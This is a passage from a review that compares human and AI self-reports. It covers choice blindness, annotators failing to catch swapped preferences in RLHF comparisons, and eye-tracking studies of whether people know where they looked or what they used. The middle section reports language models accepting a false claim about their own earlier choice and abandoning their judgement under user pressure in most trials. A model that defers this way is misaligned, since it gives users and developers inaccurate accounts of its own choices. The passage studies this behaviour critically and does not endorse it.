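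With the photographs, people reported 56% of the swaps as they happened and later picked out 84%, with few false picks. Ten people reported no swaps during the task but later identified an average of 6.7 of their eight. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Among people who reported only some swaps and later explained why they hadn't reported the others, most said they thought they had pressed the wrong key.

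Eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. If they knew it was the wrong picture, they were playing along rather than confabulating. Some people who gave fluent explanations in the Swedish experiments may also have been playing along, and no analysis of their wording would reveal it.

With the faces, people reported 60% of the swaps at the time but identified only 43% afterwards. They identified 29% of the swaps they had not reported, compared with 83% for the photographs. Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that people had noticed about two thirds of all unreported swaps. The 29% figure seems more relevant to the original experiment, which also used unfamiliar faces.

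The identification test is an imperfect guide to what people noticed at the time. Once participants know that there were swaps, they may work out which they were by recalling which picture they preferred and which they had to explain, even if they had never connected the two before. This makes silent noticing look more common than it was. Participants may also forget swaps that they did notice, which makes silent noticing look rarer. People later identified only about half of the face swaps they had reported aloud. Before revealing the swaps, the researchers also asked whether participants had noticed anything special, and those answers could not have been worked out in hindsight. In the photograph experiment, 30 of the 41 mentioned the wrong pictures.

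The pupil measurements do not depend on memory. In both experiments, pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary outcomes, whether or not the participant reported the swap. Grassi and colleagues call their evidence of silent detection conclusive, but there were few of the swaps that matter most, those that people neither reported nor identified later. After these swaps, pupils widened significantly more than after ordinary outcomes with the faces but not with the photographs, where only 16 such swaps, from 11 people, had usable pupil data. People may have noticed these swaps and forgotten them, or pupils may react to a mismatch that the person never becomes aware of. In an earlier pupil study, Pärnamets and colleagues (2023) favoured the second kind of explanation and attributed the widening after unreported swaps to mental effort.

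Swaps were easier to notice in the study that found 56% than in the 2005 study that found 13%, so the higher figure doesn't show that the original result was wrong. Eight swaps gave people more chances to become suspicious than three, and only ten of the 41 participants reported the first swap. The photographs were also easier to remember than faces. Familiarity may help even more. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children who chose between chocolate brands they knew caught about 85% of the swaps.

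Trust in the experimenter also affects how often people report a swap. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) gave 77 students a computer version of the face task, with a button for "I chose the other card". After the eighth pair, two thirds of the students saw a fake Windows error and went for help. An actor playing a researcher either dealt with it confidently or admitted that he lacked the skills. On the next swap, 44% of students who had met the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. Before the error, the reporting rates in the three groups had been between 11% and 15%. The differences were no longer significant by the last swap, but participants also reported more swaps in two further experiments that cast doubt on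 the experimenters before the task began.

The 44% is only 12 of 27 people, and the experiment does not show whether these students looked more carefully or were just readier to complain. Either way, the result is a problem for anyone who wants a human benchmark, because a brief conversation with an actor roughly tripled the reporting rate, even though it could not have changed how well the students knew their own taste in faces.

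### Annotators who compare AI answers

Chatbot developers rely on similar human choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators would notice if someone swapped their choices.

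Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For ten of the pairs, they then saw a second page with one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice in writing. On four of those pages, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. None of the ten pages showed the other answer or a label such as A or B.

The annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One annotator, given two answers about why people call Lucifer the morning star, chose the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The page then showed her the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer was itself a planet, and she praised its "specific and accurate information".

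Only 21% of the explanations clearly fitted the swapped answer. Another 34.5% fitted the answer the annotator had chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to fit either, such as "Good response. I like it". Wu suggests that annotators whose explanations fitted their original choice remembered it but could not say that the page was wrong. They may also have written their reasons without rereading the text, and so missed the swap even though they knew what they had chosen.

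Some annotators also noticed swaps without objecting. Eleven people made all 18 objections, but nine others described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end. Wu argues that missing a swap and noticing it but saying nothing are equivalent for a developer, who sees only that nobody complained. The difference still matters when the results are used as evidence about self-knowledge.

Many of the choices were probably weak to begin with. The annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and chance would give 50%. Wu also used language models to decide which explanations counted as objections. Two models agreed on every case, which is reassuring for such a simple judgment, but no human raters independently checked a sample.

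The rates for people differ greatly between experiments.

| What people chose between | Swaps | Reported at the time | Reported or identified by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces on cards | 354 | 13% | at most 26% |
| Jam and tea | 177 | 14% | 33% |
| Photographs on a screen, eight swaps each | 328 | 56% | 92% |
| Faces on a screen, eight swaps each | 184 | 60% | 72% |
| Faces on a screen, first swap only | 77 | 13% | not measured |
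| AI answers | 200 | 9% | not measured for each swap |

People often fail to report swaps even on subjects they care about. Wu cites a study of moral opinions, the kind of test Moore and Haggard had asked for, in which people reported between a third and a half of the swaps at the time.

In a separate experiment, Wu deliberately reversed some of the choices in reward models' training data to test the effect of false labels. Reversing 16% of the choices halved the average gap between a smaller model's scores for better and worse answers, while a larger model's gap halved at 33%. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who watched accuracy alone could easily miss the problem. The damage was much worse when the false labels were concentrated on close calls. The results do not show that annotators produce false labels at these rates.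 Annotators in the first experiment chose before the swap, and their failure to object afterwards does not make the original choice wrong.

### Telling a language model that it chose the other answer

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models from eight companies, using 200 pairs of answers. Each model first chose the better answer in a pair and explained why. The experimenter then replied as if the model had made the opposite choice and asked it to elaborate. If the model had chosen B, for example, the reply began "Great, so you preferred Response A". The model could either correct the mistake or accept it and defend the answer it had rejected.

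Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the false statement 99 times out of 100. The one time it did not, it praised Response A as focused and clear, though it had just called the same response "unhelpful and repetitive".

To find out how the models caught the mistake, Wu repeated the test with the reasons removed from the model's first reply, leaving only its choice. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, most sharply in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. It fell in one model, and six still caught nearly every mistake. Wu writes in the abstract that removing the reasoning makes blindness "surge from near-zero to over 50%", which describes DeepSeek-R1 but not the eleven models without a significant rise.

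Wu concludes that some models were only matching the experimenter's words against their own earlier reasons, while others went back to the answers they had compared. This is plausible, but DeepSeek-R1 could have caught the mistake without its reasons. Its earlier reply of "B" was still in the conversation and contradicted the claim that it had preferred A. Perhaps a model that has not argued for a choice is more likely to go along with a user who misremembers it. If so, the 51.7% reflects deference more than missing information.

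Models also accepted the false statement more often when their first choice had been "weak", which Wu defines as disagreeing with a human annotator's label. This is a doubtful measure of strength, since a model can disagree with an annotator and still be quite sure of its choice.

Deference does explain the result of a third test, in which the experimenter described the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and urged the model to reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%, though a model that gives in may still be able to identify its original choice. Wu excluded the other two models because a coding error had mixed the pressure with a false statement about their choice. The 91.4% is not comparable to the 91% of swaps that annotators failed to report, because this test described the choice correctly and applied pressure that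 the annotators never faced.

All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, and several are small, cheap versions, so the exact rates may not hold for newer systems. Another language model classified the replies, and a second one agreed with it in about 96% of the cases Wu checked.

### Why the human and model rates are not comparable

Annotators missed or let pass 91% of the swaps, while most of the models accepted at most 1.5% of the false statements. The tasks differed, so this gap does not show that the models know their own choices sixty times better than people do. The annotator saw one answer and had to remember whether she had picked it, whereas the model could reread both answers and its own choice in the conversation. A person with her own written note saying that she preferred B and why would seldom agree that she had preferred A.

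The tests also introduce the mistake differently. An annotator reads a page from a system she has no reason to doubt, and she may not compare it with anything. The model receives an explicit claim about its choice, which it can check word by word. The model has also usually given its reasons before the mistake, whereas the annotator gives hers afterwards. Wu's version without reasons is closer to the human task in this respect, but the model can still reread its choice.

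Deleting the model's first reply would make the tests more alike by leaving the model no record of its choice. It could still compare the two answers again and object if it preferred the other one, but this would show stable preferences rather than memory. It would be easier to leave both answers and the annotator's choice on the screen, which would give people the same record the models had. Annotators would probably then catch far more swaps. Wu notes that professional annotation platforms often display both answers throughout.

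Even a well-matched comparison would not show whether people or models know the reasons for their choices, because the swap test measures whether someone notices and reports a mismatch between a choice and its outcome. A participant can pass just by remembering which face she picked. The shoppers in the stocking experiment would surely have protested if the interviewer had handed them gloves, but they still would not have known that position affected their choice. Another participant might know exactly why she prefers one face and fail the test because she forgot which one she picked.

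The reasons people give after a swap are more revealing, but they have limits too. A woman who says she chose a face for its big eyes is wrong about that choice if the face she chose had small ones. She may still be right that she generally prefers big eyes, and right about most of her unswapped choices. Her taste might also have changed while she looked at the card, since Wu cites evidence that people carry a swapped preference into later choices.

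A model that replies "No, I preferred Response B" shows that it can read the conversation. If it adds that it preferred B because it was clearer, that claim needs a separate test, such as making B less clear and asking the model to choose again.

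## People asked where they had just looked

Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people know why they do things, but assumed that people know what they are attending to. Psychologists have since tested something close to this assumption by recording people's eye movements, asking where they looked and comparing the answers with the recordings. The answers are usually little better than guesses. This suggests a low human benchmark for an AI system's reports about what it is focusing on. However, where people look is not quite the same as what they attend to, and some of the experiments require people to remember a great deal.

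### Gaze and attention

An eye tracker estimates where on a screen a person is looking, hundreds of times a second. Software divides the recording into pauses, called fixations, and the quick jumps between them, called saccades. In *Fixation duration on natural scenes is explained by memory encoding*, a study of people looking at photographs, the average fixation lasted a little under 0.3 seconds. At that rate, a person makes about ten fixations in three seconds.

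Attention usually goes where the eyes go, but it can also move while the eyes stay still, which psychologists call covert attention. A driver can keep her eyes on the road ahead while attending to a cyclist at the edge of her view, and an eye tracker would record only the road. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections*, which used eye tracking to study how people take in corrections, therefore treats fixations as a direct sign of overt attention only, the kind that comes with a movement of the eyes. People can also look straight at something and miss it, such as an item in a kitchen cabinet or a tumour in a mammogram, to take the examples that Wolfe gives in *How Can You Look But Fail to See?*

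Many experiments have found that attention moves to a spot just before the eyes do. One theory holds that covert attention is an eye movement the brain has prepared but not carried out, though few researchers now accept its strongest form. Eye trackers are therefore better at detecting where attention went than at ruling out that it went anywhere else. If someone notices a bottle from the corner of her eye and says she looked at it, the recording will show that she is wrong, but she may be right that she paid attention to it.

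### Marking remembered fixations

In *You think you know where you looked?*, Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe (2016) had people look for a change in a scene or search it for a target. On a quarter of the trials, the researchers then asked them to mark where they thought they had just looked. They also asked people to guess where someone else would look. People were no better at remembering their own fixations than at guessing another viewer's. The guesses serve as an observer baseline, supplied by the same people who gave the self-reports. The result suggests that people could have produced their self-reports without remembering any of their eye movements.

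Guessing works because people tend to look in the same places. Goethe University Frankfurt's *Object and Scene Memory* describes people searching a picture for a jam jar. Those who had never seen the scene looked in the same places as those who had spent 30 seconds memorising it, because both groups knew where people usually keep jam. Anyone who knows this can make a good guess about where they looked.

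Kok, Aizenman and colleagues (2017), in *Even if I showed you where you looked*, tested whether people would do better if they could see where they were looking. Seventeen people searched crowded *Where's Waldo?* pictures for three seconds at a time. On a third of the trials, they then clicked on twelve places where they thought they had just fixated. The researchers drew circles around the clicks and the real fixations and measured how much the two sets overlapped. The average overlap was 26%. Chance was 21% and the ceiling was 66%, so people got only about a ninth of the way from chance to the ceiling.

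On half the trials, a bright patch followed the person's gaze across the picture while everything else was dimmer. The patch was somewhat narrower than a fist held at arm's length. It raised the overlap to 28%, a tiny but statistically significant improvement. If people did badly only because they get no clear signal of where their eyes are pointing, the patch should have helped much more. But they still had to remember about ten positions, and the patch did not make that easier.

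Marti, Bayet and Dehaene (2015) obtained a more favourable result, which Clarke, Mahon and colleagues (2017) discuss in *People are unable to recognize or report on their own eye movements*. After each search, participants clicked on the places where they had looked, in order. The clicks matched their eye movements from that search better than their eye movements on the same display earlier in the experiment, so they remembered something about the search they had just done. But they left out many fixations and added many that never happened. Marti and colleagues suggested that people may have been reporting covert shifts of attention, which an eye tracker cannot detect. If so, some of the "false" fixations were correct reports of attention.

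Clarke and colleagues have a different worry about that study. Its participants knew they would have to reproduce their eye movements, so they may have searched in a more orderly way than usual. They may also have remembered their plan, such as working from left to right, and clicked to match it.

### Recognising one's own fixations

People can often recognise things that they cannot recall, so a recognition test gives them a better chance of reporting where they looked. Foulsham and Kingstone (2013), in *Where have eye been?*, showed students 48 photographs for 2.5 seconds each and told them to remember the pictures. About ten minutes later, after a memory test, the students saw two copies of each picture, both marked with dots, and had to pick the copy whose dots showed five of their own fixations. The students did not expect this question, so they could not have prepared for it by looking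 at the pictures in a memorable way.

The students' success depended on what the other copy showed. Sixteen students had to tell their own fixations from random points, and scored well above chance. Another 17 had to tell their fixations on the picture from their fixations on a different one. They did slightly worse, though the difference could have been due to chance. A third group of 15 had to tell their fixations from someone else's on the same picture, and were right only about 55% of the time, according to Clarke and colleagues. That is about 26 pictures out of 48, when guessing would give 24. A student who recognised her own fixations on one picture in ten and guessed on the rest would average the same score.

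General knowledge can explain most of this pattern. People tend to look at the middle of a picture and at objects rather than empty sky, so a student who remembered nothing could still reject random points. Fixations from a different picture also cluster in the middle but often miss the objects in this one. Another person's fixations on the same picture fall in equally plausible places, so general knowledge no longer helps.

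The task may also have become harder because the two sets of dots were closer together. The average distance between them was 21% of the screen's diagonal when one set was random points, 16% when it was fixations from a different picture and 14% when it was another person's fixations. But with another person's fixations, students did no better on pictures where the two sets were further apart. Many of them thought they were guessing.

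Foulsham and Kingstone state in their subtitle that observers "can recognise their own fixations", but they admit that the students may have inferred the answer from their memory of the picture. A student who remembers a refrigerator may assume that she looked at it and choose the copy with a dot on the refrigerator. Clarke and colleagues designed their experiments to find out how much people rely on such inferences.

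### Inferring gaze from goals and objects

In their first experiment, 32 people searched 28 pictures from the same children's books (sold in Britain as *Where's Wally?*) for something described over headphones. One person might look for a sphinx, and another for a man with a red vase standing next to it. After all the searches, participants saw each picture again with two paths drawn on it in different colours. One showed their own eye movements, and the other showed the previous participant's.

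When both people had searched for the same thing, participants performed at about chance, even if the two people had heard different descriptions of it. When the other person had searched for something else, participants chose correctly 77% of the time if the two descriptions had nothing in common, and 64% or 66% if one description mentioned both objects. Clarke and colleagues think participants remembered what they had been looking for and chose the path that fitted it. Anyone who knew what a participant had been told to find could have done the same.

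Paths towards different targets are also easier to tell apart, which alone could have raised the scores. Clarke and colleagues reply that participants often chose the wrong path despite obvious differences between the two. A more serious limitation is that the three scores have margins of error of about ten percentage points in each direction, so a single comparison would easily miss an advantage as small as the one Foulsham and Kingstone found, where the score was 55%. The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest.

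The second experiment tested the refrigerator inference. Thirty-one people looked at photographs for three seconds each and then named about five objects they remembered. On half the trials, the experimenter also asked whether they had looked directly at a particular object. Clarke and colleagues then estimated how often people would say yes in different cases.

| The object in question | Chance of saying "yes, I looked at it" |
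|---|---|
| Neither fixated nor named | 14% |
| Fixated but not named | 33% |
| Named but not fixated | 63% |

Naming an object affected people's answers more than looking at it did. Most participants would have scored only slightly worse if they had said yes for the objects they had named and no for the others, and about a quarter would have scored better. Even more would have scored better by saying yes every time, since they had looked at about 62% of the objects they were asked about.

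Inferring gaze from memory is a sensible strategy, because people tend to remember what they look at. In *Fixation duration on natural scenes*, which analysed almost 87,000 fixations, people looked for an average of 293 milliseconds at things they later mentioned in a description, compared with 269 milliseconds at things nobody mentioned. According to Clarke and colleagues, the strategy would be right about 60–70% of the time in an experiment like theirs. A researcher who found that people were right 65% of the time could easily mistake inference from memory for knowledge of their eye movements.

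The strategy fails when someone sees an object without looking directly at it. One participant named a laptop that she had never looked straight at. Unless she guessed, she could have correctly said that she noticed the laptop, but not that she looked straight at it.

The table is also consistent with some real memory of looking. Among objects that people did not name, they said yes to 33% of those they had fixated and 14% of those they had not. But the experimenter had asked for only about five objects, so people may have remembered others without naming them, and then inferred that they had looked at those too.

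### One eye movement, replayed at once

In their third experiment, Clarke and colleagues removed the pictures and reduced the delay to half a second. Twenty-eight people moved their eyes from the centre of a blank screen to a cross on the left or right. On half the trials, the cross jumped to a new position while their eyes were moving. People rarely notice such a jump, but their eyes usually make a second movement to correct for it. The screen then replayed either the movement they had just made or someone else's, and they had to say whether it was theirs. They knew they would have to answer this question on every trial.

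The average score was 52%, and guessing would give 50%. Five people did better than chance, and the best scored 70%. Luck alone would produce about one such person in a group of 28, so some of the five probably weren't just guessing. Clarke and colleagues suggest that these people may have noticed a quirk of their recordings, such as a tremor, rather than remembered the movement.

People mostly said a movement was their own if it went straight to the target or stopped short and then continued, and said it was not if it overshot and came back. They were just as likely to mistake someone else's movement for their own when it differed in type from theirs as when it matched. They seem to have relied on a general idea of what their eye movements are like. This idea was roughly correct, since fewer than one in ten of their movements included a backward correction, but they could not use it to work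 out what their eyes had done on a particular trial.

### Noticing when the eyes go to the wrong place

People can be wrong even about mistaken eye movements, which should be easier to notice than ordinary ones. Psychologists can cause such mistakes by making a new object appear suddenly, which tends to attract the eyes even when people are trying to look elsewhere. In a 1998 experiment, Theeuwes and colleagues told people to look at the one circle that differed in colour from the rest. An irrelevant extra circle sometimes appeared, and people's eyes went to it on 30–40% of those trials. When asked at the end, participants were sure that the extra circle had not affected their eye movements.

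Belopolsky, Kramer and Theeuwes (2008) asked people after each trial whether their eyes had gone directly to the target, rather than asking about influence after many trials. People reported almost two thirds of their errors. Mahon, Clarke and Hunt (2018), in *The role of attention in eye-movement awareness*, used a similar task and question, but people reported only about a quarter of their errors. Their first experiment had 12 participants, including two of the researchers, and their second had 36.

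| Experiment | Trials with an extra circle on which the eyes went to it | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|
| Theeuwes and colleagues, 1998 | 30–40% | none, when asked at the end |
| Belopolsky and colleagues, 2008 | 16% | almost two thirds |
| Mahon and colleagues, first experiment | 51% | about a quarter |
| Mahon and colleagues, second experiment | 40% | about a quarter |

The "quarter" is an overall figure, and people differed widely. In the first experiment, the median participant reported 40% of their errors. With so much variation, two small groups could have quite different averages by chance.

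Mahon and colleagues also suggest that errors were easier to notice in 2008 because they were rarer, and Clarke and colleagues add that the extra circle always appeared far from the target. The 2018 data give little support to either idea, though both are plausible. Participants who made fewer errors were no more aware of them, and the distance between the extra circle and the target made little difference.

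The definition of an error may matter more. Mahon and colleagues counted an error whenever the eyes' total path was more than 20% longer or shorter than the direct route to the target. By this standard, people in the first experiment made errors on 37% of trials with no extra circle. Some of these were probably small detours that a participant could reasonably describe as direct. If Belopolsky and colleagues counted only more obvious errors, people would have reported a larger share of them even if they were no more aware of their eye movements.

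People may also differ in how sure they need to be before they admit to a mistake. When participants in the first experiment reported an error, they were right about 90% of the time. Errors were so common that someone reporting them at random would have been right more than half the time, but the 90% figure still suggests that participants spoke up mainly when they were fairly confident. A group more willing to report doubtful cases would have caught more errors and raised more false alarms.

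Whatever the correct rate is, knowing about the effect does not seem to help much. The two researchers who took part in the first experiment knew its purpose and still missed most of their own errors.

#### Attention that people did not report

Perhaps people miss these errors because their eyes go to the extra circle while their attention stays elsewhere. To test this, Mahon and colleagues put a letter C, facing either forwards or backwards, in both the target and the extra circle. Participants had to say as quickly as possible which way the C in the target was facing. If they had attended to the extra circle, they should have been slower when its C faced the opposite way from the target's.

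When the eyes had gone to the extra circle first, a conflicting C slowed the response by about 39 milliseconds. The delay was about the same whether or not the person reported the error. People therefore seem to have attended to the extra circle even when they said their eyes had gone straight to the target. This result is more troubling for focus reports than poor memory for gaze, because it suggests that people can also be unaware of where their attention went. It is not conclusive, since the second C might also have slowed a person whose attention was spread over the whole screen. If the brain has the attention schema that Graziano proposes, the schema may leave out many brief shifts of attention.

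Participants were more likely to report an error when their eyes had stayed on the extra circle longer. Longer looks may make people aware of the mistake, or people may look longer because they have become aware of it. They may also remember that an extra circle appeared and infer that they looked at it, as people did with the objects in the photographs.

### Testing awareness without asking for a report

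All of these experiments require people to answer a question about their eyes. But someone might know how her eyes moved the way she knows how to ride a bicycle, without being able to describe or recognise it. In *Follow the Dot*, Chua and Kosovicheva (2024) looked for this kind of knowledge. Seven people searched for a target while an eye tracker recorded them, and later followed a red dot with their eyes. The dot retraced either their own earlier gaze or another participant's. It was invisible half the time, and participants had to look where they thought it would reappear. Someone with this kind of knowledge of her own habits should have been better at predicting her own path than another person's.

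People did not follow their own gaze significantly better than someone else's. A study of seven people could easily miss a modest advantage, but *Awareness of gaze behaviour is limited*, a later report with three experiments, reached a similar conclusion. Participants were neither faster nor more accurate when the dot followed their own gaze, and they were about as accurate with the gaze of someone who searched very differently.

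Participants did follow their own gaze more accurately when the recording played forwards than backwards. This may mean they had some sense of their own eye movements. But eye movements tend to follow an order that most people share, so anyone's gaze might be easier to follow forwards. To show that the advantage was specific to participants' own gaze, the researchers would also need to compare forward and reversed recordings of other people's gaze.

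The brain does keep some record of where the eyes have been. Clarke and colleagues point out that during a long search, people return more slowly and less often to places they have already looked at, which would be hard to explain if the brain stored nothing about earlier fixations. Information can therefore guide behaviour without being available for self-report, so evidence that a person or a machine uses a record of its own attention does not show that it can report what the record contains.

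### Poor memory or poor awareness

If people know where they are looking but forget immediately, these experiments mostly measure memory, not awareness. Forgetting is a good explanation for the results of Kok and colleagues. When the bright patch followed their gaze, participants could see at every moment where they were looking, yet their clicks were almost as inaccurate as without the patch. Most people would struggle to reproduce ten positions after three seconds even if someone else had pointed them out.

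Clarke and colleagues doubt that forgetting explains the failures in their recognition test, although participants waited up to ten minutes. They cite research in which people who had studied thousands of objects could recognise small changes in them hours later. But those people were trying to remember the objects, and hardly anyone tries to remember how their eyes moved.

Their third experiment is better evidence. Participants knew the question was coming and had to remember one eye movement for only about half a second, but they still performed at about chance. Klanke, Ohl and colleagues (2026), in *In pursuit of saccade awareness*, found an even clearer result with the small jumps the eyes make to catch up with a moving object. Groups of eight to ten people followed a target for one second and then said whether they had made such a jump. Their ability to tell was close to zero, even when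 the jump made a striped pattern visible. Neither training nor instructions to make a jump on purpose improved it. However, these movements are tiny and mostly automatic, so we cannot assume that people are equally unaware of larger, voluntary ones.

Even a question asked half a second later relies on memory, so no experiment of this kind can rule out a moment of awareness that disappears before the question. People may also have been aware of a movement without recognising it in the replay, since moving your eyes feels nothing like watching a dot move across a screen. Both kinds of failure probably occur. Memory limits are enough to explain why people cannot list ten fixations, but people who cannot recognise a single movement they have just made probably never had much reportable information about it.

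Someone who asks a friend "What were you focusing on?" normally wants to know about a task or an object, and a useful answer might cover dozens of fixations. The participants who could not pick out their own path across a picture apparently remembered that they had been looking for the sphinx. A model that names the wrong document as the focus of its answer is wrong at that broader level, so people's poor memory for individual fixations is not a good excuse for the mistake.

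## People asked which information they noticed or used

People who cannot retrace their eye movements may still know which parts of a page they took in. Website designers ask visitors whether they noticed a new button, and economists ask survey respondents which facts about a product they ignored. These questions are the closest human equivalent of asking an AI system for a focus report. Researchers have compared people's answers with eye-tracking recordings.

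People's answers about which information they noticed or used can concern three different facts. Suppose a shopper picks up a jar of sauce and puts it back. Her eyes may have landed on the salt content, she may remember it a minute later, and it may have changed her decision. She could have looked at the figure and forgotten it, or rejected the sauce without looking at the label because she remembered from last week that it was salty. An eye tracker can check only whether her eyes landed on the figure.

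### Twenty home pages

*Reliability of Self-Reported Awareness Measures Based on Eye Tracking*, an article for people who test websites, reports on a study of 80 participants. Each participant saw 20 popular home pages, such as those of eBay and CNN, for seven seconds each. A second later, each page reappeared with two elements outlined in red, such as an advert and a search box. Half of the participants said whether they had definitely noticed each element, definitely not noticed it, or weren't sure. The other half rated how long they had looked at it, from 1 (no time at all) to 5 (a long time). An eye tracker recorded the eye movements of half of each group. All participants knew they would be asked about the pages.

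The answers partly reflected what people had looked at. Participants spent an average of 510 milliseconds looking at elements they said they had definitely noticed, and 200 on those they said they had not. In the other group, the averages were 615 milliseconds for elements rated 4 or 5 and 290 for those rated 1 or 2.

The researchers then scored individual answers. When a person said she had noticed an element, her answer was correct if she had looked at it for more than 250 milliseconds in total, and a false alarm if she had never fixated it. When she said she had not noticed it, her answer was correct if she had looked at it for less than 250 milliseconds in total, and a miss if she had looked for more than 500. The remaining answers counted as neither right nor wrong.

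| Question | Correct | False alarms | Misses | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did you notice it? | 55% | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| How long did you look at it? | 34% | 5% | 13% | 49% |

The article recommends the rating question to designers who want to avoid false alarms. However, these percentages are shares of all answers, and people given the rating question seldom claimed to have looked at anything for long. They gave a 4 or 5 to about 17% of the elements, whereas the other group said "definitely" for 48%. That means roughly a quarter of the high ratings were for elements the person had never fixated, compared with a fifth of the "definitely" answers. The rating question made people claim less, but their claims were no more reliable. Some of the misses are also debatable, since a person who looked at an advert for half a second out of seven could reasonably give it a 2.

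For seven of the 40 elements, the researchers secretly filled the outlined space with something that had not been on the page participants saw. Participants said they had definitely noticed 27% of these additions, compared with about 45% of elements overall. They made fewer such errors on the rating question, giving a 4 or 5 in 9% of cases.

Participants may have remembered some elements from earlier visits to the same websites, or assumed those elements were there. False alarms were more common for functional elements such as search boxes than for images and navigation menus. Most large websites have a search box, so people can easily believe they saw one. The researchers did not ask anyone who had not seen the pages to guess what was on them, so we cannot tell how much general knowledge also contributed to the correct answers.

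People are more likely to leave things out when nobody asks about specific elements. In an earlier study by Guan and colleagues, described in the article, people watched a replay of their session with a program and talked through what they had done. They had usually looked at the elements they mentioned, but they failed to mention 47% of the elements they had looked at. They may have forgotten these or thought them too dull to bring up. An unprompted list is therefore better evidence that someone noticed the items on it than that they didn't notice anything else.

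### Shoppers and nutrition labels

In *Predictors of nutrition label viewing during food purchase decision making*, Graham and Jeffery (2011) asked 203 adults in Minnesota whether they would buy each of 64 foods. A computer screen showed each food's picture, description, price and ingredients alongside its Nutrition Facts label, the standard American panel listing calories, fat and other nutrients. The researchers counted a line of the label as viewed if a participant looked at it for at least 50 milliseconds.

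Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their usual shopping. *Study*, a Time news article about the experiment, compares their answers with the eye-tracking results.

| Part of the label | Said they almost always look at it | Looked at it for almost all the foods |
|---|---|---|
| Calories | 33% | 9% |
| Total fat | 31% | 1% |
| Serving size | 26% | 1% |
| Sugar | 24% | 1% |
| Trans fat | 20% | 1% |
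| Any part | 26% | 37% |

The first five rows suggest that people greatly exaggerated, but the last suggests the opposite. The researchers explain the last row by the fact that the screen showed every label, while in a shop people usually have to turn the package round. The screen and the questionnaire therefore concerned different activities. The 64 foods also included plain items such as frozen peas. Even a careful shopper has little reason to check the fat in peas, and Graham and Jeffery found that labels on fruit and vegetables received the least attention.

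Taken literally, the answers contradict each other. A third of participants said they almost always looked at the calories on the label, but only about a quarter said they almost always looked at the label. Some may have taken the calorie question to mean "when you read a label, do you look at the calories?" A person who reads one label in five and checks the calories each time could then truthfully answer "almost always". The table also compares whole groups, so we cannot tell from it which participants were wrong about themselves.

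Survey results can depend heavily on how a habit is defined. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, 79% of American adults reported regularly using the Nutrition Facts label between 2017 and March 2020, but that figure includes people who said they used it only "sometimes". Most of the Minnesota participants would have met that standard, since more than 70% looked at some part of the average label.

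A question about habits is also harder to answer truthfully than one about what someone has just done. To say how often she reads labels, a shopper would need to remember hundreds of purchases, most of them forgettable, and count those where she read the label. She is more likely to think of a few memorable occasions, or to answer from her idea of herself as a careful eater. If a researcher asks about the jar she has just put down, she only has to recall one recent event. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts worse reports about a long series of events than about a single recent one. The Minnesota researchers could have tested the shoppers' self-knowledge more fairly by asking which lines they had read on the last label.

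Even an accurate answer about a habit is weak evidence about a particular decision. Someone who usually checks the sugar content may not have checked it this time. If she says she checked it, but bases that answer on what she usually does, she is making an inference that an outside observer who knew her habit could also make.

### Features that people say they ignored

Economists often estimate what people value by having them make a series of choices between products whose features vary. They normally assume that respondents consider every feature, or "attribute". If a respondent ignores the price, she will appear willing to pay almost anything for the other attributes. Economists call ignoring a feature "attribute non-attendance", and the simplest way to look for it is to ask people afterwards which attributes they ignored.

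Balcombe, Fraser and McSorley (2013), in *Visual Attention and Attribute Attendance in Multi-Attribute Choice Experiments*, checked these statements against eye movements and choices. Forty people aged 18 to 25 each saw 12 cards and picked which of the three food baskets on each card they would buy. Each basket had a price and traffic-light ratings for salt, sugar, fat and saturated fat, with green for low, amber for medium and red for high.

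People who said they had ignored an attribute looked at it almost as much as everyone else did.

| Attribute | Share of fixations, people who said they used it | Share of fixations, people who said they ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Salt | 19.5% | 17.4% |
| Sugar | 28.7% | 26.6% |
| Fat | 25.5% | 26.2% |
| Saturated fat | 14.8% | 11.2% |
| Price | 16.5% | 11.6% |

Only the differences for saturated fat and price were unlikely to be due to chance, and the price difference was borderline. One participant never fixated on a price on any card but named price as one of the two attributes they had considered. Balcombe, Fraser and colleagues (2017), in *Examining the Relationship Between Visual Attention and Stated Preferences*, also found only weak links between people's eye movements and the attributes they said they used.

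People who look at a rating and say they ignored it may be telling the truth, if "ignored" means that it made no difference to their choice. Balcombe and colleagues therefore estimated the attribute weights behind people's choices, and allowed two things to reduce them:

weight in the person's choices = usual weight × τ₁ × τ₂

τ₁ applies only if the person said she ignored the attribute, and τ₂ applies only if she looked at it fewer than twice on more than half of the cards. Each equals 1 when its condition isn't met. If people had in fact ignored the attributes they said they ignored, τ₁ would be zero. The estimates were 0.65 for τ₁ and 0.38 for τ₂.

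These numbers are easier to interpret as choices. Suppose someone with average preferences chooses between two baskets that differ only in their salt rating, which is amber for one and red for the other. If salt had no influence, she would choose the amber basket half the time. The estimates imply the following probabilities.

| The person | Weight given to salt | Chance of choosing amber over red |
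|---|---|---|
| Used salt, by her own account and the eye tracker's | 100% | 91% |
| Said she ignored it | 65% | 82% |
| Rarely looked at it | 38% | 71% |
| Said she ignored it and rarely looked at it | 25% | 64% |

A model that gave no weight to the attributes people said they had ignored fitted their choices far worse than a model that disregarded these statements. The best model used both the statements and the eye movements to reduce the weights, so each contained some information that the other lacked. Balcombe and colleagues conclude that when people say they ignored an attribute, they mean that it mattered little.

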